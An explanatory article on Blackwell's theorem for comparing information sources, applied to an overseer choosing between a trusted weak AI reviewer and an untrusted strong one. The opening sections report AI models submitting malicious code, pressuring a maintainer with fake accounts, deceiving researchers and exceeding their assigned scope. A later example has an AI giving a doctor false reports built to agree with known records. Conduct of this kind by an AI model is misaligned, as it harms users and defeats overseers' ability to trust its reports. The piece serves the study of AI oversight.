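# Blackwell comparisons of information sources and the decision to consult an untrusted AI

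## The decision to consult a source, and how to write a source down

The comparison of experiments, a branch of statistics and economics, studies when one source of information is more useful than another to someone making a decision. The statistician David Blackwell gave the field its central theorem in papers of 1951 and 1953. A source is anything whose output depends on a fact that the decision-maker does not know, such as a medical test, a geological survey or a colleague's opinion. The basic theory treats every source as an instrument whose error rates are known and do not change with the stakes of the decision.

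Unlike an instrument, an AI system may slant its reports to serve aims of its own. Suppose an overseer (the person or institution that must decide and may consult a source first) has to approve or hold back a piece of code, and two AI systems can review it. The stronger one knows far more about software than the overseer and would seldom miss a flaw, but it may slant its review. The weaker one misses many flaws but reports whatever it finds. The overseer wants to know when the weaker system is good enough, and Blackwell's comparison seems a natural tool for finding out.

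### Why the problem arises now

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on AI alignment and control. The fund stood at over £15 million in August 2025, when UK AISI published its agenda *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*. By February 2026, UK AISI put the total at £27 million and had chosen the first 60 projects. Part of the agenda covers information design, the study of who reveals what to whom and why. There, UK AISI notes that current models already flatter and deceive, which is arguably a sign of strategic behaviour, and asks what information such models will choose to reveal as they become more strategic.

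The agenda points researchers to existing economic work on cheap talk (messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify), verifiable disclosure, persuasion and delegation. Two of its open problems resemble the overseer's: how to use a model safely when its user already knows that it is misaligned, and whether the user can get more information out of a deceptive model by restricting the form of its messages. The agenda also notes that AI differs from the settings in most of the economic literature because developers can change a model's aims through training, in response to its earlier behavior, and a model that knows this may act to avoid the change.

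This worry is a practical one. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). No real-world harm followed. The maintainer faced much the same decision as the overseer above, and some of the advice came from the party that wrote the malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replicated the episode in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its correct answers to direct questions were a poor guide to what it would do.

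The other episode concerns the link between ability and honesty. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the launch of a model that looked set to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, because in internal tests it had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting the actions it had taken. One cancelled model does not establish a trend, but it is enough to show that an overseer cannot infer a system's honesty from its ability.

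### The decision and the two reviewers on paper

To compare sources, the overseer first has to write down the decision. The *state* is the unknown fact that the payoff depends on, here whether the code is safe or flawed. The *prior* is the probability of each state before any source has reported, here 1/2 each. The overseer can ship the code or hold it. Shipping pays +1 if the code is safe and −3 if it is flawed, and holding pays 0 either way. Together, the states, actions, payoffs and prior make up a *decision problem*, as defined in *Multi-agent decision making* (2026).

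If p is the probability that the code is safe, shipping pays on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only when p exceeds 3/4. The overseer therefore needs to be at least 75% sure of safety before shipping makes sense. At the prior of 50%, shipping would lose 1 on average. With no source to consult, the overseer holds and gets 0.

A *report* is whatever the source sends back, here either "clean" or "warning". An *experiment*, in Blackwell's sense, is the source written as a table that gives the probability of each report in each state. Each row of the table belongs to one state and sums to 1. The weaker reviewer, T (for trusted), errs 30% of the time in either state. The stronger reviewer, S, errs 5% of the time if it is honest.

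| State of the code | T: "clean" | T: "warning" | S if honest: "clean" | S if honest: "warning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Flawed | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

These are about the simplest possible experiments. With two equally likely states and the same error rate in both, one number describes the whole source, and *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) uses this form. Real reviewers seldom fit it. A tool might miss flaws more often than it raises false alarms, and then the table needs two error rates. The number of reports can also differ from the number of states. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture with worked code, has an example with three reports, whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. The middle report is equally likely in both states, so it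 amounts to "no opinion".

### What a report does, and what a source is worth

The *posterior* is the probability of each state after the overseer has taken a report into account by Bayes' rule. For a clean report from T the calculation runs

P(safe | clean) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

A warning from T lowers the probability of safety to 0.3. Each report occurs half the time, so the two posteriors average to 0.5, the overseer's prior. The average posterior, weighted by how often each report occurs, equals the prior in every experiment, so an overseer who reads a source correctly cannot expect in advance that it will make the code look safer, however good the source is.

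The *value of a source* is the best expected payoff with the source minus the best expected payoff without it, for one given decision. In symbols, with x for reports, s for states, a for actions and u for the payoff,

value = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).

To apply the formula, the overseer finds the best action after each possible report, averages the payoffs over the reports, and subtracts the best payoff available without a report. The calculation for the two reviewers follows.

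| Source and report | Chance of the report | Probability of safety | Payoff from shipping | Best action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, "clean" | 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.20 | Hold | 0 |
| T, "warning" | 0.5 | 0.30 | −1.80 | Hold | 0 |
| Honest S, "clean" | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 | Ship | 0.80 |
| Honest S, "warning" | 0.5 | 0.05 | −2.80 | Hold | 0 |

Honest S is worth 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.4. A perfect reviewer would be worth 0.5, so S provides most of the value any source could. T is worth nothing, even though it is right 70% of the time and its reports shift the probabilities. A clean report from T leaves the overseer only 70% sure, below the required 75%, so the overseer holds the code whatever T reports, and information that never changes the action has no value in this sense. For a reviewer with the same accuracy q in both states, where q is at least one half, the value in this decision is zero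 up to q = 0.75 and 2q − 1.5 from there on. Improving T's accuracy from 70% to 74% would therefore add no value, while improving it to 80% would add 0.1.

### Trusted and untrusted sources

All of this takes the tables as given, and the table for S is conditional on S being honest. A *trusted source* is one that the overseer assumes will report what it observes, so its experiment is fixed and known. An *untrusted source* may choose its reports to serve some other end. Neither term describes accuracy, and T is trusted even though it is wrong three times in ten. S is untrusted but may well be honest. The UK AISI agenda mentions two possible grounds for relying on an AI to supervise other models, that it is honest or that it is incapable of deceiving its users. A weak model could qualify on the second ground even if nobody has established what its goals are.

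A source that lies can still be useful if the overseer knows how it lies. Suppose S reversed every report, sending "clean" where an honest S would send "warning", and vice versa. An overseer who knew this would read the reports backwards, and S would still be worth 0.4. An overseer who took the same reports as honest would ship 95% of the flawed code and 5% of the safe code, for an average payoff of 0.5 × (0.05 − 3 × 0.95) = −1.4. The reports are identical in both cases, so the difference of 1.8 comes entirely from the overseer using the wrong table.

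Checking a source against known facts gives an overseer only limited protection, because a false report can agree with those facts. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) give a medical example in *Friend or Foe*, in which a treatment works for 40% of patients. The doctor gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who does not, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. A doctor who knows only this treats nobody and gets 0. An AI then receives a patient attribute that happens to separate the 40% who need the treatment from the 60% who do not. If the AI reports this truthfully, the doctor treats the right 40% and averages 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI can instead report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This false report agrees with the doctor's records, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The doctor then treats the entire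 larger group, none of whom benefit, and averages −0.6 per patient.

Fudenberg and Liang take an extreme case, in which the misaligned AI knows the truth and wants the exact opposite of what the doctor wants. The case is useful as a bound, though few people would forecast that a real system will behave this way. It shows how far below zero the value of a source can fall for someone who takes its reports at face value. The value of a source with a known table can never fall below zero for an overseer who decides alone and updates correctly, since such an overseer can always ignore the report.

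### Three questions that sound alike

Honest S is worth 0.4 and T is worth 0 in one decision, but these values change with the decision. If shipping flawed code meant a loss of 1 instead of 3, the overseer would need to be only 50% sure that code is safe before shipping it, and T would be worth 0.2 against 0.45 for honest S. If the loss stayed at 3 but 60% of code were safe to begin with, a clean report from T would raise the probability that the code is safe to about 78%, which is enough to ship it, and T would be worth 0.06. Honest S does better in both variations, but examples can't establish that it always will. Blackwell's theorem gives the exact condition for one source to be at least as good as another in every decision. Many pairs of sources don't meet it; *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) describes agreement among all decision-makers about two experiments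 as a strong requirement.

An overseer can sometimes replace a better source with a worse one and lose nothing. Suppose the loss from shipping flawed code is 30 instead of the original 3. The overseer now needs to be almost 97% sure the code is sound before shipping it, and even a clean report from an honest S gives only 95%. Both reviewers are therefore worth nothing, so T can replace S at no loss, although S is still more accurate than T by as much as before. With the original loss of 3, replacing S with T gives up 0.4. If the overseer doubts that S is honest, that 0.4 is also in doubt, because the overseer gives up only what S would actually have delivered.

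The separate values of two sources don't determine whether the second is worth adding to the first. Under the original payoffs, if the reviewers' errors are independent once the state is fixed, an overseer who already has honest S gains nothing from T. Even when S reports "clean" and T reports "warning", the probability of safety is still about 89%, so the overseer ships anyway. But an overseer who has only T gains from adding a second reviewer exactly as good as T, although each is worth 0 alone. When both report "clean", the probability of safety rises to about 84%, the overseer ships, and the pair is worth 0.5 × (0.49 − 3 × 0.09) = 0.11. This gain depends on the errors being independent. If the second reviewer is a copy of T that makes the same mistakes on the same code, its report adds no information and the pair is worth 0.

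## Blackwell's theorem: when one source is better for every decision

Honest S has done at least as well as T in every decision tried so far, whether the loss from shipping flawed code was 1, 3 or 30. An overseer cannot try every decision, but Blackwell's theorem gives a single test, which involves no payoffs, of whether S always does at least as well. The overseer uses the two tables to check whether adding noise to the reports of S could reproduce the reports of T.

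### Adding noise to a source

Suppose a device sits between honest S and the overseer and reverses each report with probability 5/18, or about 28% of the time. If the code is safe, the overseer now reads "clean" with probability

0.95 × 13/18 + 0.05 × 5/18 = 0.70.

If the code is flawed, the overseer reads "warning" with the same probability. These figures match T's, so T is a *garbling* of S, meaning that it can be produced from S by adding noise that does not depend on the state. The 5/18 is the difference between the two error rates divided by 1 minus twice the lower rate, (0.30 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10). The same formula works for any two reviewers that each err equally often in both states and do no worse than chance, provided the better one beats chance. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, sets the proof as an exercise.

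In general, write one source as a table P, with entry Pᵢ(x) for the probability of report x in state i, and the other as a table Q. Then Q is a garbling of P if there is a third table K such that Q = PK, or entry by entry

Qᵢ(y) = Σₓ Pᵢ(x) K(x, y) for every state i and every report y.

K(x, y) is the probability that the device turns report x into report y. Its entries are nonnegative and each row sums to 1, so K is a *row-stochastic* matrix. In the example, K has 13/18 on the diagonal and 5/18 off it. The same K must work in every state. If K could depend on the true state, the device could turn a useless source into a perfect one, and the definition would not distinguish between sources.

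S cannot be rebuilt from T. A device that did so would have to pass on T's reports unchanged with a probability k that satisfies 0.7k + 0.3(1 − k) = 0.95, which gives k = 1.625, and a probability cannot exceed 1. QuantEcon runs the same kind of check by computer on its three-report source, whose middle report amounts to "no opinion". Splitting the middle report evenly between the other two yields a two-report source that is right 75% of the time. The program finds this K almost exactly, but the best K it finds in the other direction misses by 0.14.

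Losing the "no opinion" report can greatly reduce the source's value. In the original shipping decision, a clean report from the three-report source raises the probability of safety to 86%, and the source is worth 0.15. After the garbling, a clean report raises it only to 75%, where the expected payoff from shipping is 0, and the source is worth 0.

### The theorem and where it came from

Take any finite set of states and two experiments P and Q with finitely many reports. By Blackwell's theorem, the following conditions are equivalent:

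- Garbling: there is a row-stochastic matrix K with Q = PK.
- Value: in every decision problem and for every prior, P is worth at least as much as Q.
- Spread: for every prior, the posteriors that P produces are a mean-preserving spread of the posteriors that Q produces, which means roughly that they lie further out but have the same average.

When these conditions hold, P *Blackwell-dominates* Q. Honest S dominates T, so no overseer does better with T alone than with honest S alone, whatever their payoffs and prior.

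Liang and QuantEcon both note that "every prior" can be replaced by any one prior that gives every state some probability, because changing the prior has the same effect as changing the payoffs. For example, an overseer who thinks 60% of code is safe, gains 1 from shipping safe code and loses 3 from shipping flawed code faces the same problem as one who thinks 50% is safe, gains 1.2 and loses 2.4. T is worth 0.06 to both overseers.

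In *Comparison of Experiments*, a paper for a 1950 symposium at Berkeley, Blackwell (1951) credited the comparison to a private communication from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. They called one experiment more informative than another if a statistician using it could attain every combination of expected losses, one for each state, that was attainable with the other. Their definition needs no prior. Blackwell added the garbling condition, which he called sufficiency, and proved that it implies theirs. He could prove the converse only for two states, and wrote that whether it held in general was "not known".

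Sherman and Stein soon proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) then gave a new proof that also covers infinitely many outcomes. Some writers therefore credit all three, including van Rooyen (2025), whose *On Experiments* calls the result the Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem. Sherman pointed out to Blackwell that several of the two-state results, for finite distributions, were already in the 1934 book *Inequalities* by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, in a somewhat disguised form.

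### Why garbling and value agree

One direction of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose Q = PK and the overseer has P. After receiving a report x, the overseer can draw a made-up report y with the probabilities in row x of K, then take the action that would be best after receiving y from Q. In every state, the made-up reports are as frequent as Q's real ones, so the overseer's expected payoff is the same as with Q. The best use of P is at least as good as this one. For example, if shipping flawed code brings a loss of 1, an overseer who scrambles the reports of S gets T's value of 0.2, while one who reads them directly gets 0.45.

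The other direction is harder, because it has to produce a K from nothing but a long list of payoff comparisons. Liang, following a 2019 proof by de Oliveira, argues by contradiction. Suppose that Q is not a garbling of P. The tables PK that the overseer can make from P form a closed, bounded and convex set, and Q lies outside it. A separating hyperplane therefore exists, which here means a set of numbers v(i, y), one for each entry of the table, such that

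Σ v(i, y) Qᵢ(y) > Σ v(i, y) (PK)ᵢ(y) for every row-stochastic K.

Suppose a decision has one action for each report of Q, action y has payoff v(i, y) in state i, and all states are equally likely. An overseer with Q who always takes the action matching the report has an expected payoff equal to the left-hand side divided by the number of states. An overseer with P chooses an action or a mixture of actions for each report, and any such rule is a matrix K. The expected payoff with P is therefore the right-hand side divided by the number of states, which is less. So if Q is not a garbling of P, Q gives a higher expected payoff than P in at least one decision.

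For example, let P be T and Q be honest S. Let v be 1 where the report matches the state and 0 elsewhere. The matching entries of S add up to 1.9, while those of T add up to at most 1.4, however the overseer garbles it. The corresponding decision is to guess the state and receive 1 for a correct guess, which yields 0.95 on average with S and 0.70 with T.

Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, uses a different proof, from a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and Girshick, which turns the problem into a zero-sum game. One player picks a decision rule based on Q, trying to make garbled P perform as badly as possible by comparison, and the other player picks the garbling. The value condition guarantees that the second player has an adequate reply to each decision rule separately. Because the game has an equilibrium, one garbling is adequate against all of them. The proof shows that the overseer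 can use a single garbling K to imitate Q for every decision, which is surprising because each decision could have required a different one.

### What domination does to the posteriors

A clean report from T leaves the overseer 70% sure that the code is safe. Suppose the report came from scrambling S, and the overseer then learns what S originally reported. The probability of safety rises to 95% with probability 13/18 or falls to 5% with probability 5/18, which still averages 70%. A warning from T leaves the overseer at 30%, which then rises to 95% with probability 5/18 or falls to 5% with probability 13/18. The posteriors of S are therefore a mean-preserving spread of those of T, meaning that each posterior of T is split into more extreme ones with the same average.

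Spreading out the posteriors can raise the average payoff but never lower it, because the best payoff is a convex function of the probability of safety, p. The overseer's best payoff is the larger of 0 and 4p − 3, which is flat up to p = 3/4 and rises from there. In any decision, the best payoff is the highest of several straight lines, one for each action, and is therefore convex. Blackwell proved the converse for two states in 1951.

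With only two states, a much smaller set of decisions is enough to test whether P dominates Q. QuantEcon and Börgers both give a version of this test, which uses the average amount by which the posterior exceeds a threshold t, counting it as zero when it falls short. P dominates Q exactly when this average is at least as high under P as under Q for every t between 0 and 1. For the overseer, this means P only has to do at least as well as Q in every ship-or-hold decision, and considering decisions with more than two actions never changes the result. At the original threshold of 3/4, honest S has a posterior of 0.95 half the time, so its average excess is 0.1. The payoff from shipping rises by 4 for each unit of p, so the value of S is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, the value found earlier.

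One source can leave less entropy than another without dominating it. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, starts at 1 bit when both states are equally likely. T leaves 0.88 bits on average and honest S leaves 0.29. A dominating source leaves no more uncertainty on average than the other, by entropy or any other concave measure. But lower entropy doesn't prove dominance, because, as Liang points out, a single measure such as variance ranks every pair of sources, while Blackwell's comparison leaves many pairs unranked.

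### How to test two sources

For two states, the overseer can run the test on a graph. The overseer can use a source as an alarm by fixing, for each report, the probability of raising the alarm. Each such rule has a false-alarm rate (how often the alarm goes off when the code is safe) and a detection rate (how often it goes off when the code is flawed). The source's *ROC curve* plots the highest detection rate at each false-alarm rate. For honest S, the curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) through (0.05, 0.95) to (1, 1), and for T it runs through (0.30, 0.70) instead. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, S can detect up to 96% of flaws and T up to 70%.

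When there are two states, one source dominates another exactly when its ROC curve is nowhere below the other's. Blackwell described this case in 1953 in terms of the two kinds of error, and researchers in several fields still use it this way. *On the suboptimality of linear codes for binary distributed hypothesis testing* (2026) applies it to coding schemes, and *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) applies it to privacy, using a curve that gives the lowest miss rate for each false-alarm rate.

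A source that dominates another is never worth less, but their curves may touch, and the two can be worth the same for some decisions. The curve of QuantEcon's three-report source has corners at (0.1, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.9), and the corner of its garbled version, (0.25, 0.75), lies halfway between them. If the loss from shipping flawed code is 1, both sources are worth 0.25. If the loss is 3, the three-report source is worth more.

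When there are two states and each source has only two reports, the overseer can compare sources without the graph. Blackwell showed in 1951 that one such source dominates another exactly when its two posteriors enclose the other's. Honest S therefore dominates T, because its posteriors, 0.05 and 0.95, enclose T's, 0.30 and 0.70.

For three or more states, the overseer can look for K directly. The entries of K must be nonnegative, each row must sum to 1, and PK must equal Q. These constraints are linear in the entries of K, so this is a linear feasibility problem, which standard software can solve. With five states and two sources of ten reports each, there are 100 unknowns and 60 equations. If no K exists, the solver can return a certificate of infeasibility, which amounts to a payoff table under which Q does better than P. The overseer can then inspect that specific decision and perhaps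 dismiss it as irrelevant.

*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives a shortcut when source P has exactly as many reports as there are states. It uses a reference state 0 that gives every report of both sources a positive probability. Each report x of P has a list of ratios Pᵢ(x)/P₀(x), one for each other state i, and each report of Q has a list defined the same way. With three states, each list has two numbers, so each report is a point in the plane. If P's three points do not lie on one line, they form a triangle, and P dominates Q exactly when every point of Q lies inside the triangle or on its edge. With more states, the triangle becomes a simplex, its higher-dimensional counterpart.

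The criterion works because each point in the plane has only one set of weights λⱼ that sum to 1 and express it as a weighted average of the three corners. Those weights determine K, through

K(xⱼ, y) = Q₀(y) λⱼ(y) / P₀(xⱼ).

The rows of this K always sum to 1, so K can fail only if it has a negative weight, which means that the point lies outside the triangle. The criterion allows Q to have any finite number of reports, but it does not cover a source P with extra reports inside the simplex. For such a source, the overseer would go back to the linear problem. Liu verified the finite theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

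If P has fewer reports than there are states, Liu's argument still works, but the points of Q must lie in the same lower-dimensional space as those of P. An example in Blackwell's 1951 paper shows how severe this restriction can be. Take a source that sends a warning with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in three states. In any two-report garbling of it, the warning probability in the middle state must be the average of the other two. The source therefore dominates one with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, but not one with 0.25, 0.51 and 0.75. Blackwell took the example as a sign that "more informative" is quite a strong relation when there are more than two states.

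Real monitors sometimes have a structure that guarantees dominance. In one class that Liu studies, two monitors record the outcome of the same pass-or-fail audit, and each flips the outcome at its own error rate, which is below one half and the same in every state. The monitor with the lower error rate dominates for any number of states, and the extra noise follows the formula that gave 5/18 above. The overseer needs to know that both monitors record the same audit, because similar overall accuracy is not enough.

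### When every diagnosis is weaker but imitation fails

With several kinds of failure, an overseer might compare two monitors one failure at a time. Liu has an example in which this goes wrong. There are three states: no failure, failure 1 and failure 2. If failure 1 has occurred, monitor A names it outright with probability 0.4, and if failure 2 has occurred, with probability 0.8. Otherwise A sends noise, a report drawn at random with probabilities 0.1 for "none" and 0.45 for each failure. Monitor B works in the same way with the same noise, but it names failure 1 with probability 0.39 and failure 2 with probability 0.1. B is weaker on both. The full tables are:

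| State | A: "none" | A: "failure 1" | A: "failure 2" | B: "none" | B: "failure 1" | B: "failure 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Failure 1 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.061 | 0.6645 | 0.2745 |
| Failure 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.405 | 0.505 |

A garbling of A would have to match B's "failure 1" column in all three states. B is nearly as good as A at naming failure 1, so the overseer would have to pass on 98.6% of A's "failure 1" reports unchanged. B is much worse at naming failure 2 and often reports failure 1 in its place, so the overseer would also have to relabel 39.4% of A's "failure 2" reports as "failure 1". The equations force both figures. When there is no failure, these relabelled reports alone would produce "failure 1" with probability

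0.45 × 0.986 + 0.45 × 0.394 = 0.621,

but B sends it with probability 0.45. The ratio of the two is 1.38. In Liu's terms the capacity is 1, so the imitation needs 38% more than there is. If B were weaker than A by the same proportion on both failures, the total would never exceed 1 and A would dominate.

The theorem implies that B is the better monitor for some decision, such as the following. Suppose the three states are equally likely. Intervening has a payoff of 2 if failure 1 has occurred, 1 if failure 2 has occurred and −3.2 if nothing is wrong, and not intervening has a payoff of 0. Intervening has a negative expected payoff after every report from A, though only slightly negative after either failure report, so A is worth 0. It has a positive expected payoff after B reports "failure 1", and B is worth about 0.10.

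A's report of failure 1 almost rules out failure 2, which helps an overseer whose response depends on the kind of failure. But the overseer in this example would intervene in either case and mostly needs to know whether anything is wrong. The chance that nothing is wrong is 37% after A reports failure 1 and 30% after B does. Someone who compared the monitors by their strength on each failure would have bought A.

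### Choosing a source and adding one

When one source dominates another, the worse source may or may not be worth adding to the better one. As Liang notes, a garbling relation does not determine how two sources' reports vary together. The two tables are the same whether T is a noisy copy of S or errs independently.

If the loss from shipping flawed code is 30, each reviewer alone is worth 0. But if their errors are independent, two clean reports raise the probability that the code is safe to nearly 98%, and the two reviewers together are worth 0.5 × (0.95 × 0.7 − 30 × 0.05 × 0.3), or about 0.11. So T can be worth consulting in addition to S, even though S dominates it. Börgers therefore distinguishes between one experiment being more informative than another and one experiment making another redundant.

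Evidence that the overseer already holds, such as test results, can also affect whether one source dominates another. Blackwell proved that if one source dominates another, it still dominates after the overseer adds a third source to each, provided the third is independent of both once the state is fixed. If the third source's errors are correlated with theirs, the first source may no longer dominate. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica have defined a stronger form of dominance, which requires one source to dominate the other after any third source is added to both, correlated or not.

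### What the theorem assumes

In the proof that a dominating source is at least as good, one overseer receives a report, may add noise to it, and then acts. This setup relies on five assumptions.

The theorem assumes that each source is a fixed experiment, with one table that doesn't change with the stakes or with what the overseer intends to do with the report. S dominates T given the table S has when it is honest. If S behaves differently when more is at stake, the comparison has to be redone with a different table.

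The overseer also knows the table. S dominates T if S errs at most 30% of the time. It also does if it errs at least 70% of the time, because the overseer can then reverse the reports. But an overseer who cannot tell which case applies does not know whether to reverse them.

The overseer updates on each report by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action. To test how far the theorem depends on Bayes' rule, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, considered people whose beliefs after a report systematically distort the correct posterior, in a way that may depend on the prior. For these people, the rankings of sources by value and by information agree only if the distorted rule is equivalent to Bayes' rule applied to beliefs on a transformed scale. Otherwise, a source that contains more information need not be more valuable.

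Blackwell's theorem assumes that consulting a source takes no money, time or attention. When information has a price, economists subtract that price from the expected payoff, and a dominated source can then be the better choice. If shipping flawed code means a loss of 1, honest S is worth 0.25 more than T, so an overseer who must pay 0.30 more for S does better with T.

Finally, the theorem assumes that nobody else reacts to which source the overseer has. The payoff depends only on the state and the overseer's action, and the prior is the same under either source. An overseer with S can imitate the reports of T, but not the behaviour of a programmer who writes more careful code, or hides flaws better, after learning which reviewer will read it.

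## Sources that the ordering cannot rank

Many pairs of sources fail Blackwell's test in both directions, so each is better for some decision. Suppose source E1 flags 60% of flawed code and no safe code, while E2 flags all flawed code and half of safe code. Code that E1 flags is then certainly flawed, and code that E2 passes is certainly safe. E1's ROC curve runs from (0, 0.6) to (1, 1), and E2's runs from (0, 0) through (0.5, 1). The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of 37.5%, so neither source dominates.

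With even odds, an overseer who acts on every flag loses only through missed flaws with E1 and only through false alarms with E2. If a missed flaw costs m and a false alarm costs f, the expected costs are

E1: 0.5 × 0.4 × m = 0.2m, and E2: 0.5 × 0.5 × f = 0.25f.

E1 is therefore better when a missed flaw costs less than 1.25 times a false alarm, and E2 when it costs more. At extreme costs the overseer would do better to ignore some of the reports, but this doesn't move the cutoff. In the shipping decision a false alarm forgoes a gain of 1, so the cutoff is a loss of 1.25 from shipping flawed code. The values of all four sources at even odds are:

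| Loss from shipping flawed code | T | E1 | E2 | Honest S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

E2 misjudges 25% of all code and honest S only 5%, yet E2 is worth more once the loss exceeds 9, because code that S reports as clean still has a 5% chance of a flaw. An overseer can therefore sometimes gain by replacing a source with a much less accurate one, even when the more accurate source is honest.

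### Decisions with a natural order

Blackwell's order ranks one source above another only if it is at least as useful for every possible decision, including decisions nobody faces. In 1988 the statistician Erich Lehmann proposed a comparison that covers only *monotone* decisions. In these, the states and the actions are both ordered, and if a higher action is better than a lower one in some state, it is also better in every higher state. Choosing how closely to scrutinize a piece of code when the severity of its flaws is unknown would usually be a monotone decision. Lehmann's comparison also requires the reports to be ordered, with higher reports relatively more likely in higher states.

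Let F(x | θ) be the probability that the first source reports x or less in state θ, and G(y | θ) the same for the second source. For each report y of the second source, let x(θ) be the first source's report with the same rank in state θ, so that F(x(θ) | θ) = G(y | θ). The first source is more *accurate* in Lehmann's sense if, for every y, x(θ) never falls as θ rises.

Two meters measure a quantity θ, which can be any number. The first meter's error is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the second's between −0.75 and 0.75. For a given θ, the first meter's reading at the same percentile as a reading y from the second is x = θ + (y − θ)/1.5 = (2y + θ)/3. This rises with θ, so the first meter is more accurate. But Blackwell's order doesn't rank the two. Suppose the overseer must bet on the fractional part of θ and knows nothing about its whole part. A reading from the first meter narrows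 θ to an interval exactly one unit long, which contains every fractional part once, so it doesn't help with the bet. A reading from the second narrows θ to an interval 1.5 units long, which contains half of the fractional parts twice, so the overseer can bet on that half with a 2/3 chance of winning. Restricting attention to monotone decisions excludes this sort of bet.

In 2000, Persico applied Lehmann's order to bidders who acquire information before an auction. Athey and Levin identified the comparison of sources that fits each of several classes of monotone payoffs, and Quah and Strulovici extended Lehmann's result in 2009 to a wider class of payoffs. These results don't help rank E1 and E2, because there are only two states. With two states, every decision becomes monotone once the overseer sorts the actions by how much higher their payoff is in one state than in the other, so Lehmann's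 order ranks no more pairs than Blackwell's.

### Ranking by information

Entropy does rank E1 and E2. At even odds, E1 leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the state on average and E2 leaves 0.69. E1 therefore removes more uncertainty, which means it has higher *mutual information* with the state. But in the original shipping decision, with a loss of 3, E1 is worth 0 and E2 is worth 0.25.

Mutual information is the value of a source in one particular decision, where the overseer announces a probability for each state and receives a payoff equal to the logarithm of the probability announced for the true state. An overseer facing a different decision has no special reason to rank sources by mutual information.

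Information theorists call one source *more capable* than another if it has at least as much mutual information for every prior, which is a stricter requirement. A dominating source is always more capable, but the converse fails, a result by Körner and Marton (1975) cited in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017). Varying the prior doesn't change the logarithmic payoff, and the overseer may care about some distinctions between states far more than others.

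### How much a substitute can lose

Blackwell's test returns only a yes or a no. The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure in 1964 of how far a source is from passing it. In the finite form that Liu uses, the *deficiency* of P relative to Q is

d(P, Q) = min over K of maxᵢ Σ_y |Qᵢ(y) − (PK)ᵢ(y)|,

where K is any row-stochastic matrix. The overseer garbles P to resemble Q as closely as possible, and d is the mismatch that remains in the worst state. It is zero exactly when P dominates Q, and a standard linear program finds it.

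The mismatch limits what the overseer can lose by using P instead of Q. Let πᵢ be the prior probability of state i, and Rᵢ the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in that state. Suppose the overseer treats each garbled report from P as if it came from Q. In state i, the expected payoff then falls short of Q's by the sum of the differences Qᵢ(y) − (PK)ᵢ(y), each multiplied by the payoff of the action taken after y. Because the differences add up to zero, this sum is at most half their total size times Rᵢ. Therefore

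value of Q − value of P ≤ ½ d(P, Q) × Σᵢ πᵢRᵢ.

The bound depends on the decision only through the size of its stakes. When T replaces honest S, d is 0.5. If the loss from shipping flawed code is 1, the payoffs range over 1 in both states and the bound is 0.25, which is exactly what the overseer gives up. With a loss of 3, the bound is 0.5 and the overseer gives up 0.4. With a loss of 30, the bound is almost 3.9, but the overseer gives up nothing. The bound has to cover every decision with the same stakes, so it can be much larger than what the overseer gives up in a particular one.

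Each source in an unranked pair is deficient relative to the other. The deficiency is 2/7 when E1 replaces E2 and 2/5 when E2 replaces E1.

Rauh and colleagues use another measure, *unique information*. It is the least information, in bits, that one source could add to the other across all possible correlations between their errors. It is also zero exactly when the other source dominates, but unlike deficiency, it depends on the prior.

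### Many independent reports

Several reports from one source can dominate equally many from another even when a single report does not, which answers a question Blackwell asked in 1951. Suppose E3 reveals the state half the time and otherwise reports "no opinion", while E4 always gives an answer and is wrong 10% of the time in either state. In the original shipping decision, a single report is worth 0.30 from E4 and 0.25 from E3. If the loss is 30, E4's report is worth 0 and E3's is still worth 0.25, so neither source dominates the other on a single report.

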